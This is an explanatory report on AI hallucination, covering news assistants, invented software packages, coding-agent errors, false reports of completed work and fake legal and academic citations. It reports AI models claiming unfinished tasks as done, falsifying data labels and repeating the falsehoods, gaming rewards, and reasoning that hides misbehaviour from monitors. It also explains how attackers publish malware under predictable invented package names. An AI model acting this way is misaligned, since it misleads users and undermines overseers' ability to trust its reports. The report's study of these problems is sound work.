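The question about Musk's origins is a typical entity question, and assistants did comparatively well on it, as expected for someone so famous. The earthquake question also has a short answer and names a specific event, but the death toll kept changing as rescuers found more victims. SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, so it can't detect this failure. In late May 2025, three assistants even got "Who is the Pope?" wrong, naming Francis, who had died in April. Copilot named him and gave the date of his death in the same reply.

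The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions added by individual broadcasters. For some questions about developing stories, the most accurate reply would have been that nobody knew yet.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. But the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the models themselves improved. The tested models are also old by now. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports the EBU's July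 2026 appeal for AI regulation alongside the same October 2025 figures.

### Answers about images that weren't there

Files can fail to reach a model for ordinary reasons. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Anthropic's Claude, lists several: a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a length limit may cut a file short, or a link may lead to a login page. The model may then receive empty or garbled input with no error message. It can still write a plausible summary from the user's request and the file's name.

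OpenAI tested an extreme version of this in 2025 by removing every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It measured how often a model's reply was deceptive, for example because the model answered as if it had seen the chart. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by removing important content from users' requests, disabling some of the tools the model relied on, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. There, o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have, and gpt-5-thinking on 53%. Much of the fall from 87% to 9% may therefore reflect practice with missing inputs rather than a general ability to recognise when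 an answer is impossible.

Neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI removed the image every time. The number of users affected also depends on how often files go missing:

share of uploads that produce an invented account = share that fail × share of failures the model conceals

If one upload in 200 failed, a model that behaved like o3 would invent an account of about one upload in 230, and one that behaved like gpt-5-thinking would do so for about one in 2,200. The one-in-200 failure rate is an assumption, and the actual rate would vary between products. A developer could reduce it without changing the model, by having the software check whether a file contains readable text and warn the user if it doesn't.

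## What do coding assistants and agents make up?

Some of a model's inventions cause an error within seconds. For example, a program usually stops if it tries to open a file that the model made up. Other inventions produce no error. A command to install an invented package will succeed if someone has since published a package under that name, and an agent can tell a user that it ran tests when it didn't.

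### Packages that don't exist

When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that anyone can publish on a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A programmer installs one by typing its name, and the installer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name.

In the best-known study of this problem, published in 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The rate averaged about 5% for commercial models and almost 22% for open ones, though all of those models are now obsolete and the percentages don't describe current ones. An invented name can do worse than break a program, because an attacker can publish malicious code under it. When the researchers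 repeated prompts that had produced invented packages, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten attempts, which makes them easier for an attacker to predict.

An attacker can exploit that consistency by asking popular models for code, noting which invented package names recur, and publishing malicious software under one of them. Anyone who later installs that package on a model's advice gets the attacker's code. Checking that the package exists doesn't protect developers, because the attacker has created it. They would also have to check who published it and when.

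Package names resemble the subject of an entity question, since each refers to one specific thing. But the user typically asks for a program that does some job without naming a package, so the model has no package name to recognise until it writes one. The request therefore doesn't meet the first of the four conditions from the circuit studies.

### Files and functions that don't exist

A coding agent makes assumptions about a project every time it opens a file or runs a command. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) checked these assumptions in runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run tests to fix reported problems in Python projects. They counted a tool call as hallucinated if the call relied on something untrue about the project or the tools at that moment. In one example, an agent tried to import "env" from a module that offered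 only "Env". In another, it imported "textual.src", although the project's folders were arranged as "src/textual".

The researchers started with a 2024 public collection of 80,036 runs and kept at most one failed run and one successful run for each problem. That left 3,560 failed and 838 successful runs, with 120,801 tool calls in total. Automatic rules picked out calls that had led to suspicious error messages. Two of the researchers then compared each call with the state of the project at that point, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls.

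That is 7.9% of the calls in the runs the researchers kept. Dividing by the 80,036 runs in the original collection would be meaningless, because they didn't look for errors in most of them. Of the runs they kept, 43.9% contained at least one hallucinated call, but this figure depends on the mix of failed and successful runs. The rate was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones, and the sample has about four failed runs for every successful one. An equal mix would have given about 39%. The search also began with error messages, so it would have missed any false assumption that didn't produce one.

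The table shows which assumptions were wrong, according to Shan and colleagues. One run can appear in several rows.

| The agent wrongly assumed that | Share of hallucinated calls | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A path it gave to the file editor was valid | 36.2% | 946 |
| It could import a module or package | 24.5% | 689 |
| A function, class or similar item existed | 17.5% | 471 |
| A tool accepted the format of its request | 12.7% | 101 |
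| A path used in a command was valid | 7.2% | 249 |
| The editor had a certain file open, or a file had a certain line | 2.0% | 131 |

The second row is the closest to what Spracklen and colleagues measured, with 2,346 calls, or 1.9% of all calls in the sample. The two rates aren't comparable, though, because the row also includes failed imports of the project's own code and of real packages that weren't installed. All 1,220 badly formatted requests in the fourth row came from only 101 runs, about 12 in each, which suggests that a few agents kept repeating a request that couldn't work.

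Most of these errors waste time rather than cause direct harm. Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes in which they could identify the command the agent intended to run. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran it correctly, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 486, the agent never tried again, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and then failed the task.

Wrong paths in an agent's calls may be more a sign that it is struggling with a project than a reason it fails. The evidence comes from the researchers' own remedy, StateMirror, a program that checks a proposed call against the project before the agent runs it. In a test on 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct and, judging from its reported scores, it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, while the best language model used as a judge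 took almost 18 seconds. When the researchers connected it to a live agent on 79 affected tasks, the agent corrected 97.8% of the calls that drew a warning. The agent solved about as many tasks as before, though running time fell by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%.

It is also unclear whether these calls count as hallucinations. A programmer exploring an unfamiliar project tries paths that turn out to be wrong, and nobody calls that lying or inventing. A tool call isn't a statement to the user, and it is a false claim only if we read a command to open a file as asserting that the file exists. The invented package fits the usual meaning of hallucination better, because the model recommends it to someone who may act on the advice.

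### Where an agent's errors start

An agent's final answer can be wrong because of something it did many steps earlier. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 trajectories to test whether language models could find the step responsible. They ran seven agent programs, mostly built on the old models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on questions from existing benchmarks. Some questions came from SimpleQA, but here the agents could search for the answer.

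The researchers treated a trajectory as hallucinated if its final answer was wrong. They identified the cause as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to a right answer. In their opening example, the agent mixed up the definitions of three regions called X, Y and Z in its first step. It then passed the wrong values to a Python program, which ran correctly but returned a wrong result, so someone who looked only at the Python call would have blamed the wrong step.

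They sorted the causes into five categories, four of which have subcategories, for a total of 14 types. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical agent that has to find out how much more rain fell in Bergen than in Oslo in 2024.

| Category | What it covers | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Starting from a false fact, or setting the wrong subgoals | The agent plans to compare the number of rainy days |
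| Retrieval | A poor search query, a wrong source or a misleading summary | It searches for the 2023 totals |
| Reasoning | Factual, mathematical, scientific or general errors | It finds both totals and subtracts them wrongly |
| Human interaction | Wrong information from the user | The user says the figures are in inches, and the agent converts millimetres as if they were |
| Tool use | A missing call, a wrong argument, conflicting calls or an unnecessary tool | It requests the weather record for Oslo, Minnesota |

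This idea of hallucination covers much more than making things up. It includes subtraction errors and mistakes that the user introduced. An agent that relies on what its user said has been faithful to the material it was given, even if its answer is false.

Of the 693 trajectories, 443 (64%) contained hallucinations, but this isn't an error rate for agents because the researchers filtered the sample. They removed runs that ended without an answer or had only one or two steps. They also had four language models judge each trajectory and dropped those on which all four agreed, which left only the difficult cases.

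Models did badly at tracing the errors to the step responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best and found the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use were by far the hardest to trace. The five commercial models found the responsible step in an average of 11.6% of those cases, and GPT-5 did so in 4.9%, which is worse than chance. GPT-5 also did worse on longer trajectories, with its overall accuracy falling from 40.3% on those of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with 11 or more. People found the task difficult too, and annotators agreed on the step 77.9% of the time before discussing their disagreements. Any study that relies on a language model to identify what kind of hallucination an agent committed, and where, is subject to some of this uncertainty.

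### Errors in office software

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The tasks included deleting a misfiled document and finding a time when a colleague was free. The study scored each run by comparing the service's database before and after. An agent passed only if it made every required change and no others, so it got no credit for merely reporting success.

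The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models they tested, look for errors in 3,955 of the runs. It found a hallucination in 36.8% of them. Rates ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 48.4% and Gemini 3 Flash at 34.1%. These rates are per run, and a run can involve dozens of steps, so they aren't comparable to the 7.9% of single calls in StateMirror.

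The 36.8% combines several types, including invented outcomes, actions, states and capabilities. Pysklo and colleagues placed invented parameters in a separate group with other mistaken parameters, which affected 43.3% of runs. A parameter is a value that the agent puts into a request, such as the identifier of a folder. Suppose someone asks an agent to share a folder with Maria:

- **Invented parameter:** it makes up an identifier for the folder instead of looking it up.
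- **Invented action:** it reports that it sent Maria an invitation, but it never made the request.
- **Invented capability:** it offers to notify her by text message, which the service can't do.
- **Invented outcome:** it requests the change, the service rejects it, and the agent reports that Maria now has access.

The researchers give a real example of the last type. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise files into a research hub, a shared set of files on Box. Software has to create hubs through commands that Box introduced in July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature called Collections and got an empty response. It checked the list of collections, found only "Favorites", and then reported that it had completed the task. When the researchers supplied the documentation, the same model created the hub, added the files and checked the result.

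Hub tasks test the models on unfamiliar material, because Box introduced the Hub commands after most of the models' training data ended. Documentation raised the average score by 19 points on these tasks, but by only 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Across all four services, it reduced the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 percentage points. If half the runs had documentation, the share fell from about 47% to about 26%.

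Not knowing the right commands clearly contributes to these errors, much as not knowing a person's birthday leads to a wrong guess. It explains why Haiku used the wrong feature, but it can't fully explain the false report about the research hub. By the time Haiku announced success, the service had returned two responses that pointed to failure.

### When the tool is right and the answer is wrong

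An agent can choose the right tool, get the right data and still misreport it. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* isolated the reporting step in an agent that presents flight options to travellers. The study ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for 200 trials. In each trial, the agent received a saved list of real flights and an instruction on how to present it. It did not have to search for flights or weigh preferences.

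In three of the conditions, the language model wrote out the flights, as formatted text or in one of two structured formats. In all three, between 11% and 13% of the values were altered, for example by a wrong departure time, a shortened name or a missing row. The three formats differed mainly on the longest lists. With one format, the model cut the list short without saying so. With another, it reached an output limit and broke off, and with the third, it finished the list but took 50% longer.

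The percentage overstates how much of the output was false. A shortened airline name may be clear, while a departure time listed an hour late can make someone miss a flight, yet both count as altered. But a traveller needs several values to be right at once. If each of six values for a flight had an independent 12% chance of being altered, 54% of flights would have at least one altered value. The true share is probably lower, since one missing row counts as several altered values.

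In the fourth condition, the software sent the flight data straight to the user's screen and the model wrote only the accompanying text, so every value was correct. The results also appeared 3.8 times faster than with formatted text. The developers of the Taiwanese nursing tool used the same solution, taking vital signs directly from the patient's record. This approach works for tables of flights or temperatures, but not when the user needs the model to combine or interpret the results.

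The correct departure time is in the model's input, so the model only has to copy it, not recall it. No test of factual knowledge would reveal this weakness, because a model could recall every airline timetable correctly and still copy the time wrong.

### Does reasoning training make agents invent tools?

Developers increasingly train models to write out their reasoning before acting, which helps the models with long tasks. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training also makes models more likely to use tools that don't exist. They wrote requests that each needed a particular tool from a set of 296, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?", and then withheld that tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the right reply was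 for the model to admit that it couldn't help. A language model judged whether the tested model had instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tool-use tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each successful attempt. They trained one version to reason before calling a tool and another to call it directly. They also tested two newer Qwen models that let the user turn reasoning on or off.

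| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

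Yin and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the training results. Training the model only on school mathematics also raised both rates, so it hadn't just become too accustomed to calling tools. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than three points, so it hadn't stopped following instructions in general. On an independent test of multi-step tool use, its score rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

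The paper's conclusion that reasoning itself causes the increase in hallucination is harder to accept, because the version trained to reason also learned far more from its training. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. It may have hallucinated more because training had changed its behaviour more, with reasoning only the means of that change. The comparison within the Qwen3 models is cleaner because only the reasoning setting changes, and the effect there is mostly small. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, the difference between 4.1% and 5.4% is about four replies out of 296. Only its increase from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool is large.

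Evidence from newer models points the other way, though it comes from different tests. OpenAI gave models questions that required a web search and made the search tool fail. In August 2025, the reasoning models o3 and gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively 61% and 11% of the time, respectively. In OpenAI's December 2025 results, the rates were 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In a simpler OpenAI test from September 2026, search was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at their highest reasoning effort.

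Reasoning models can therefore become much better at admitting that a tool is missing. OpenAI had prepared gpt-5-thinking for this by training it with tools disabled. Yin and colleagues found that corrective training also worked on their model, but made it substantially worse at tasks. OpenAI's comparisons show that better reasoning doesn't have to come with a higher hallucination rate. They don't contradict the narrower finding that reasoning training raises the rate if developers do nothing to counter it, because none of them turns reasoning on and off in the same model.

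Progress has also been uneven. With a broken search tool, GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1, but it was considerably more likely to answer questions about missing images. OpenAI attributed part of that to prompts with strict instructions, such as to answer only with an integer. A model that follows such an instruction exactly can't report that the image is missing.

### False claims of completed work

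When an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, software can reject the call. A false report at the end of a task is harder to catch, because the user may have delegated the work to avoid checking each step. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that o3's responses sometimes included false claims that it had taken actions or completed tasks.

To provoke such claims, the company gave models coding tasks that they couldn't finish, for example because the agent had no network access or the job was too large. It classified 47% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 17% for gpt-5-thinking, which it had trained to admit failure on such tasks. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 25.6%, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.2 figure includes more than false reporting, because the model tended to write the whole program from scratch when the task didn't match the code it was given. OpenAI considered this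 arguably benign, since the model had made a real attempt and hadn't simply claimed success.

Rates from impossible tasks show how a model behaves when it can't succeed, not how often users receive a false report. The closest figures for users come from OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning in ChatGPT conversations, which covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two earlier models.

| Model | Responses flagged as deceptive |
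|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% |

The first two figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card and the last two from its update for GPT-5.2. They cover more than models lying about their work, though people sometimes quote them as the rate of such lies. OpenAI's category also includes answers that sound more certain than the reasoning behind them and various ways of gaming a reward. In the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, it had skipped citations that its instructions required, often because it had no relevant source to cite. Claims that unfinished work is finished must therefore make up only part of each total.

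The monitor also makes mistakes. On a set of conversations that OpenAI had labelled, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. If it performed equally well on real traffic, these errors would nearly cancel out, and the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be about 2.0% instead of 2.1%. But the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common deception is in the sample, and OpenAI doesn't say how common it was in the labelled set.

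*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI forecasts such rates before a release by having the new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations, as it did for GPT-5.4. The main study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but it excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These exclusions are a larger problem for anyone interested in agents, because people are most likely to hand over a long task and rely on the report at the end in those settings.

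Williams and colleagues' worst forecast also involved tool use. Most of their predictions for GPT-5.4 came within a factor of two to five of the rate they later observed. But they predicted a form of cheating with the calculator tool in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and observed it in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to the difficulty of recreating the environment a model worked in. A web page may have changed, or a tool may respond differently the second time.

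OpenAI came closer to ordinary agent work when it tested GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) at level 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. Level 3 is for serious overreach, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI gives exaggerated claims of success as a typical example of low-severity misbehaviour, so 0.063% is not the rate of false reports. Flags at levels 1 and 2 appeared on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Those flags also cover many other faults, so the rate of false reports is below those totals, but OpenAI's published figures don't show how far below.

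In a separate set of coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Together, the results are reasonable evidence that false reports became less common from Sol to Astra. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the monitor for the Codex tasks relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

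### Is a false report a hallucination?

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card has separate sections on hallucinations and deception, and it puts false claims of completed work under deception. It defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The distinction makes sense because a model that gives the wrong birthday may lack the correct date, while a model that reports passing tests after the test program printed "3 failed" had the right answer in its input. More knowledge or a web search would not have prevented the false test report.

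The likely causes differ too. Guessing raises a model's score on a short-answer benchmark because some guesses are right. During training, a false report earns a high reward if the grader accepts it, and OpenAI suggests that this is how models learn to make such reports. If so, the remedy is to reward honest admissions of failure and build graders that check the work, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

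One reason to keep the word "hallucination" is that an error isn't necessarily deceptive just because the model had the contrary evidence. Nobody can observe a model's intentions, and a trajectory can show that the evidence was in the model's input but not that the model used it. The failed test may have appeared 200 steps earlier, among thousands of lines of output. Claude Haiku 4.5 received an empty response from Box, which a careless reader might take to mean that nothing had gone wrong. Hoang's travel agent had the correct flight times in its input and still changed some of them, but it would be odd to call that deception.

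A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether a false report is deception. If a model writes that the tests failed and then tells the user that they passed, "deception" describes the mismatch accurately, even if we don't know what the model intended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes a clearer case from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Mentioning harm should not fix a simple failure to read the data, so Astra was evidently able to label the data correctly. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims to a person who asked.

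Both kinds of false report are hallucinations under this report's definition, because each states as fact something that the tool results contradict. They are faithfulness errors, and an invented completed action is also a fabrication. Because the definition depends only on the output and the material behind it, an evaluator can apply it without deciding what the model knew. However, a single rate that combined these errors with wrong birthdays would be misleading, since a change in training could reduce one kind of error without affecting the other.

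Evaluators can also measure false reports without reading the model's reasoning. Pysklo and colleagues' test already records what changed in the database during each run. Comparing that record with the agent's closing message would show how often the agent claimed a change that never happened, and the result wouldn't depend on how openly the model reasons.

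## What do fake citations in courts and journals show?

Fake citations are some of the best-documented fabrications in ordinary use because anyone can check whether a court case or journal article exists, and because courts and journals leave public records. A false report of completed work, by contrast, can go unnoticed in a long log.

### How a case enters the court record

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, put the total at more than 2,000 in November.

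*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database isn't meant to cover every fake citation, and it omits those that nobody notices or that a lawyer withdraws before a judge comments on them.

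Each entry is a decision, which may cover many errors. Charlotin labels the errors by type:

- **Fabricated:** the cited case doesn't exist.
- **False quotes:** the filing attributes words to a case that don't appear in it.
- **Misrepresented:** the case is real, but the filing misdescribes what it decided.

The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, has ten errors of the first type, one of the second and seven of the third. The labels also cover material other than case law. In one early entry, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for filing a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

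Charlotin's page doesn't total these labels across cases, but an analysis on Social Science Space of incidents from May 2023 to mid-December 2025 found that fabricated citations were the most common type. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The ranking partly reflects how easy each type is to catch. A free search can reveal that a case doesn't exist, but as Hicks points out, someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument.

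Most entries in the database involved people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in 2026 by the download date. For Britain, Lee (2026) classified 64% of the entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear, and the collection includes suspected and disputed cases. These figures don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many documents each group prepares with AI.

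Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named an AI tool, most often ChatGPT. These entries therefore can't show whether newer models invent fewer cases, or how many of the fake citations came from products that could search a legal database.

### A precedent that didn't exist

In October 2026, two High Court judges ruled on a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, to continue prosecuting a 14-year-old boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

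The boy's solicitors had asked the CPS to reconsider the charge. On 21 April, a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and her written record cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times. The reference has the standard form for a ruling by the Court of Appeal's criminal division, and the title looks normal because English courts often use initials to protect a child's identity. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS didn't disclose the record until 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered that the case didn't exist.

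The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers objected that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* weren't in *R v JTB* either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the false citation made no difference to the outcome.

Rose (2026) quotes the judges' reasoning in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and that several of them were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. The prosecutor had relied on an invented source for legal principles that the court did not find to be wrong. A test that checked only whether those principles were correct would have missed the fabrication.

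The judgment doesn't mention AI. The CPS told the Guardian that the error came from online legal research, and the newspaper said it understood that an AI search summary had supplied the case. If so, the prosecutor may have searched for a point of law and received a summary with a citation she hadn't asked for.

The CPS had already cited fake authorities to the High Court in an extradition appeal. According to the Law Gazette, it used two nonexistent cases to argue that the reasoning in *Pilecki v Poland*, a real 2008 House of Lords decision, still applied. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS accepts generative AI may have been the immediate source but blames its own failure to check. The errors were found before the hearing, so they didn't affect that outcome either.

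### Checking 111 million references

Court records contain only the fakes that someone noticed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead searched for fakes in the reference lists of 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They looked only for titles that don't exist, and checked the 111 million references in four steps:

1. They extracted each reference's title and looked for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. They accepted close matches to allow for small errors. This step matched 95.1% of references.
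2. They used the model GPT-4o-mini to remove references that probably weren't to academic work, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for what was left. They accepted a reference if there was a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

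Even 1.54% of 111 million is about 1.7 million references, and many of those still unmatched after the last step have nothing to do with AI. When the researchers checked unmatched references by hand, they found badly formatted entries and real works missing from the main databases.

They therefore needed to know how many references would have gone unmatched without AI. In all four archives they studied, the unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose sharply in 2023, and the estimated number of fakes grew fastest from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier rate as the normal level of error and attribute the excess to AI. They used a regression, but the basic calculation is

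estimated invented references = number of references × (current unmatched rate − unmatched rate before 2023)

The table shows their estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Archive | Contents | References checked | Estimated share invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
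| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

From these trends, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

### Why the total is an estimate

The figure of 146,932 fake references is an estimate based on the rise in unmatched references. Suppose an archive receives 100,000 references a month, and the unmatched share has risen from 1% before 2023 to 1.4% now. Ordinary errors would be expected to account for 1,000 of the 1,400 unmatched references, so the estimate is 400 fakes, though the calculation can't identify which 400 they are.

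The estimate also depends on the rate of ordinary errors staying the same. If it had risen from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because authors now cite more obscure sources, the estimate would fall from 400 to 300. If authors had started using software that tidies their references, the rate might have fallen, and 400 would be too low. Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar results. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing, which is good evidence that AI caused much of the rise.

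Two further assumptions affect the annual total. The researchers projected the last four months of 2025 from earlier trends. They also examined only a tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers and evidently scaled the result up to the whole archive. In the sample itself, 0.27% of the references would be closer to 800 a month, but their figure is 8,140, which makes up almost two-thirds of the August estimate.

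Zhao and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound because their matching was lenient. The Google Scholar step may also miss some fakes, because the method can count an invented reference as real if several authors have copied it into their papers. The researchers found a growing number of titles that exist on Google Scholar only as references in other papers.

The method also can't detect when a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues believe this problem is more common than invented titles. It is the scientific equivalent of Charlotin's "misrepresented" label, and both records undercount it for the same reason.

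### What gets past moderators and editors

Before a paper appears on arXiv, moderators screen it with the help of automated tools. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept most papers, and they don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in submissions passed moderation.

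Journals seem to have caught an even smaller share. The researchers checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure is hard to interpret because some of the unmatched references may be obscure but real works that an editor had no reason to remove.

Fake citations are hard to spot partly because the papers that contain them tend to have only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. An editor who checks three references in a list of 50 will probably find that all three exist. Papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications had higher rates of invented references.

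### Asking ten models for references

The audit of published papers can't show how often a model invents a reference when someone asks for one, because authors find many references themselves and may delete a model's worst suggestions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured this directly by asking ten models for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. None of the models could search, and most were small or mid-sized and are now old.

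The models produced 69,557 references, which Naser compared with records in three databases. He scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. His headline hallucination rates, which range from 11.4% to 56.8%, count any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. He also tried a threshold of 65.

| Model | Hallucinated, threshold of 80 | Hallucinated, threshold of 65 |
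|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower threshold is much more believable. Naser describes the references that scored between 65 and 79 as probably real, but they make up 58.3% of those he counted as hallucinated. He had a model with web search check 75 of them, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 reduces the hallucination rate across all ten models from about 42% to 17%.

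Whether a reference counts as fake also depends on which details a researcher checks. A reference with exactly the right title but the wrong authors and year would score 60, so Naser would count it as hallucinated at either threshold, but Zhao and colleagues would accept it because the title exists. This is one reason not to compare Naser's percentages with the 0.2% to 1.9% in the archives. A more important reason is that Naser checked only references from models, while most references in published papers probably came from people.

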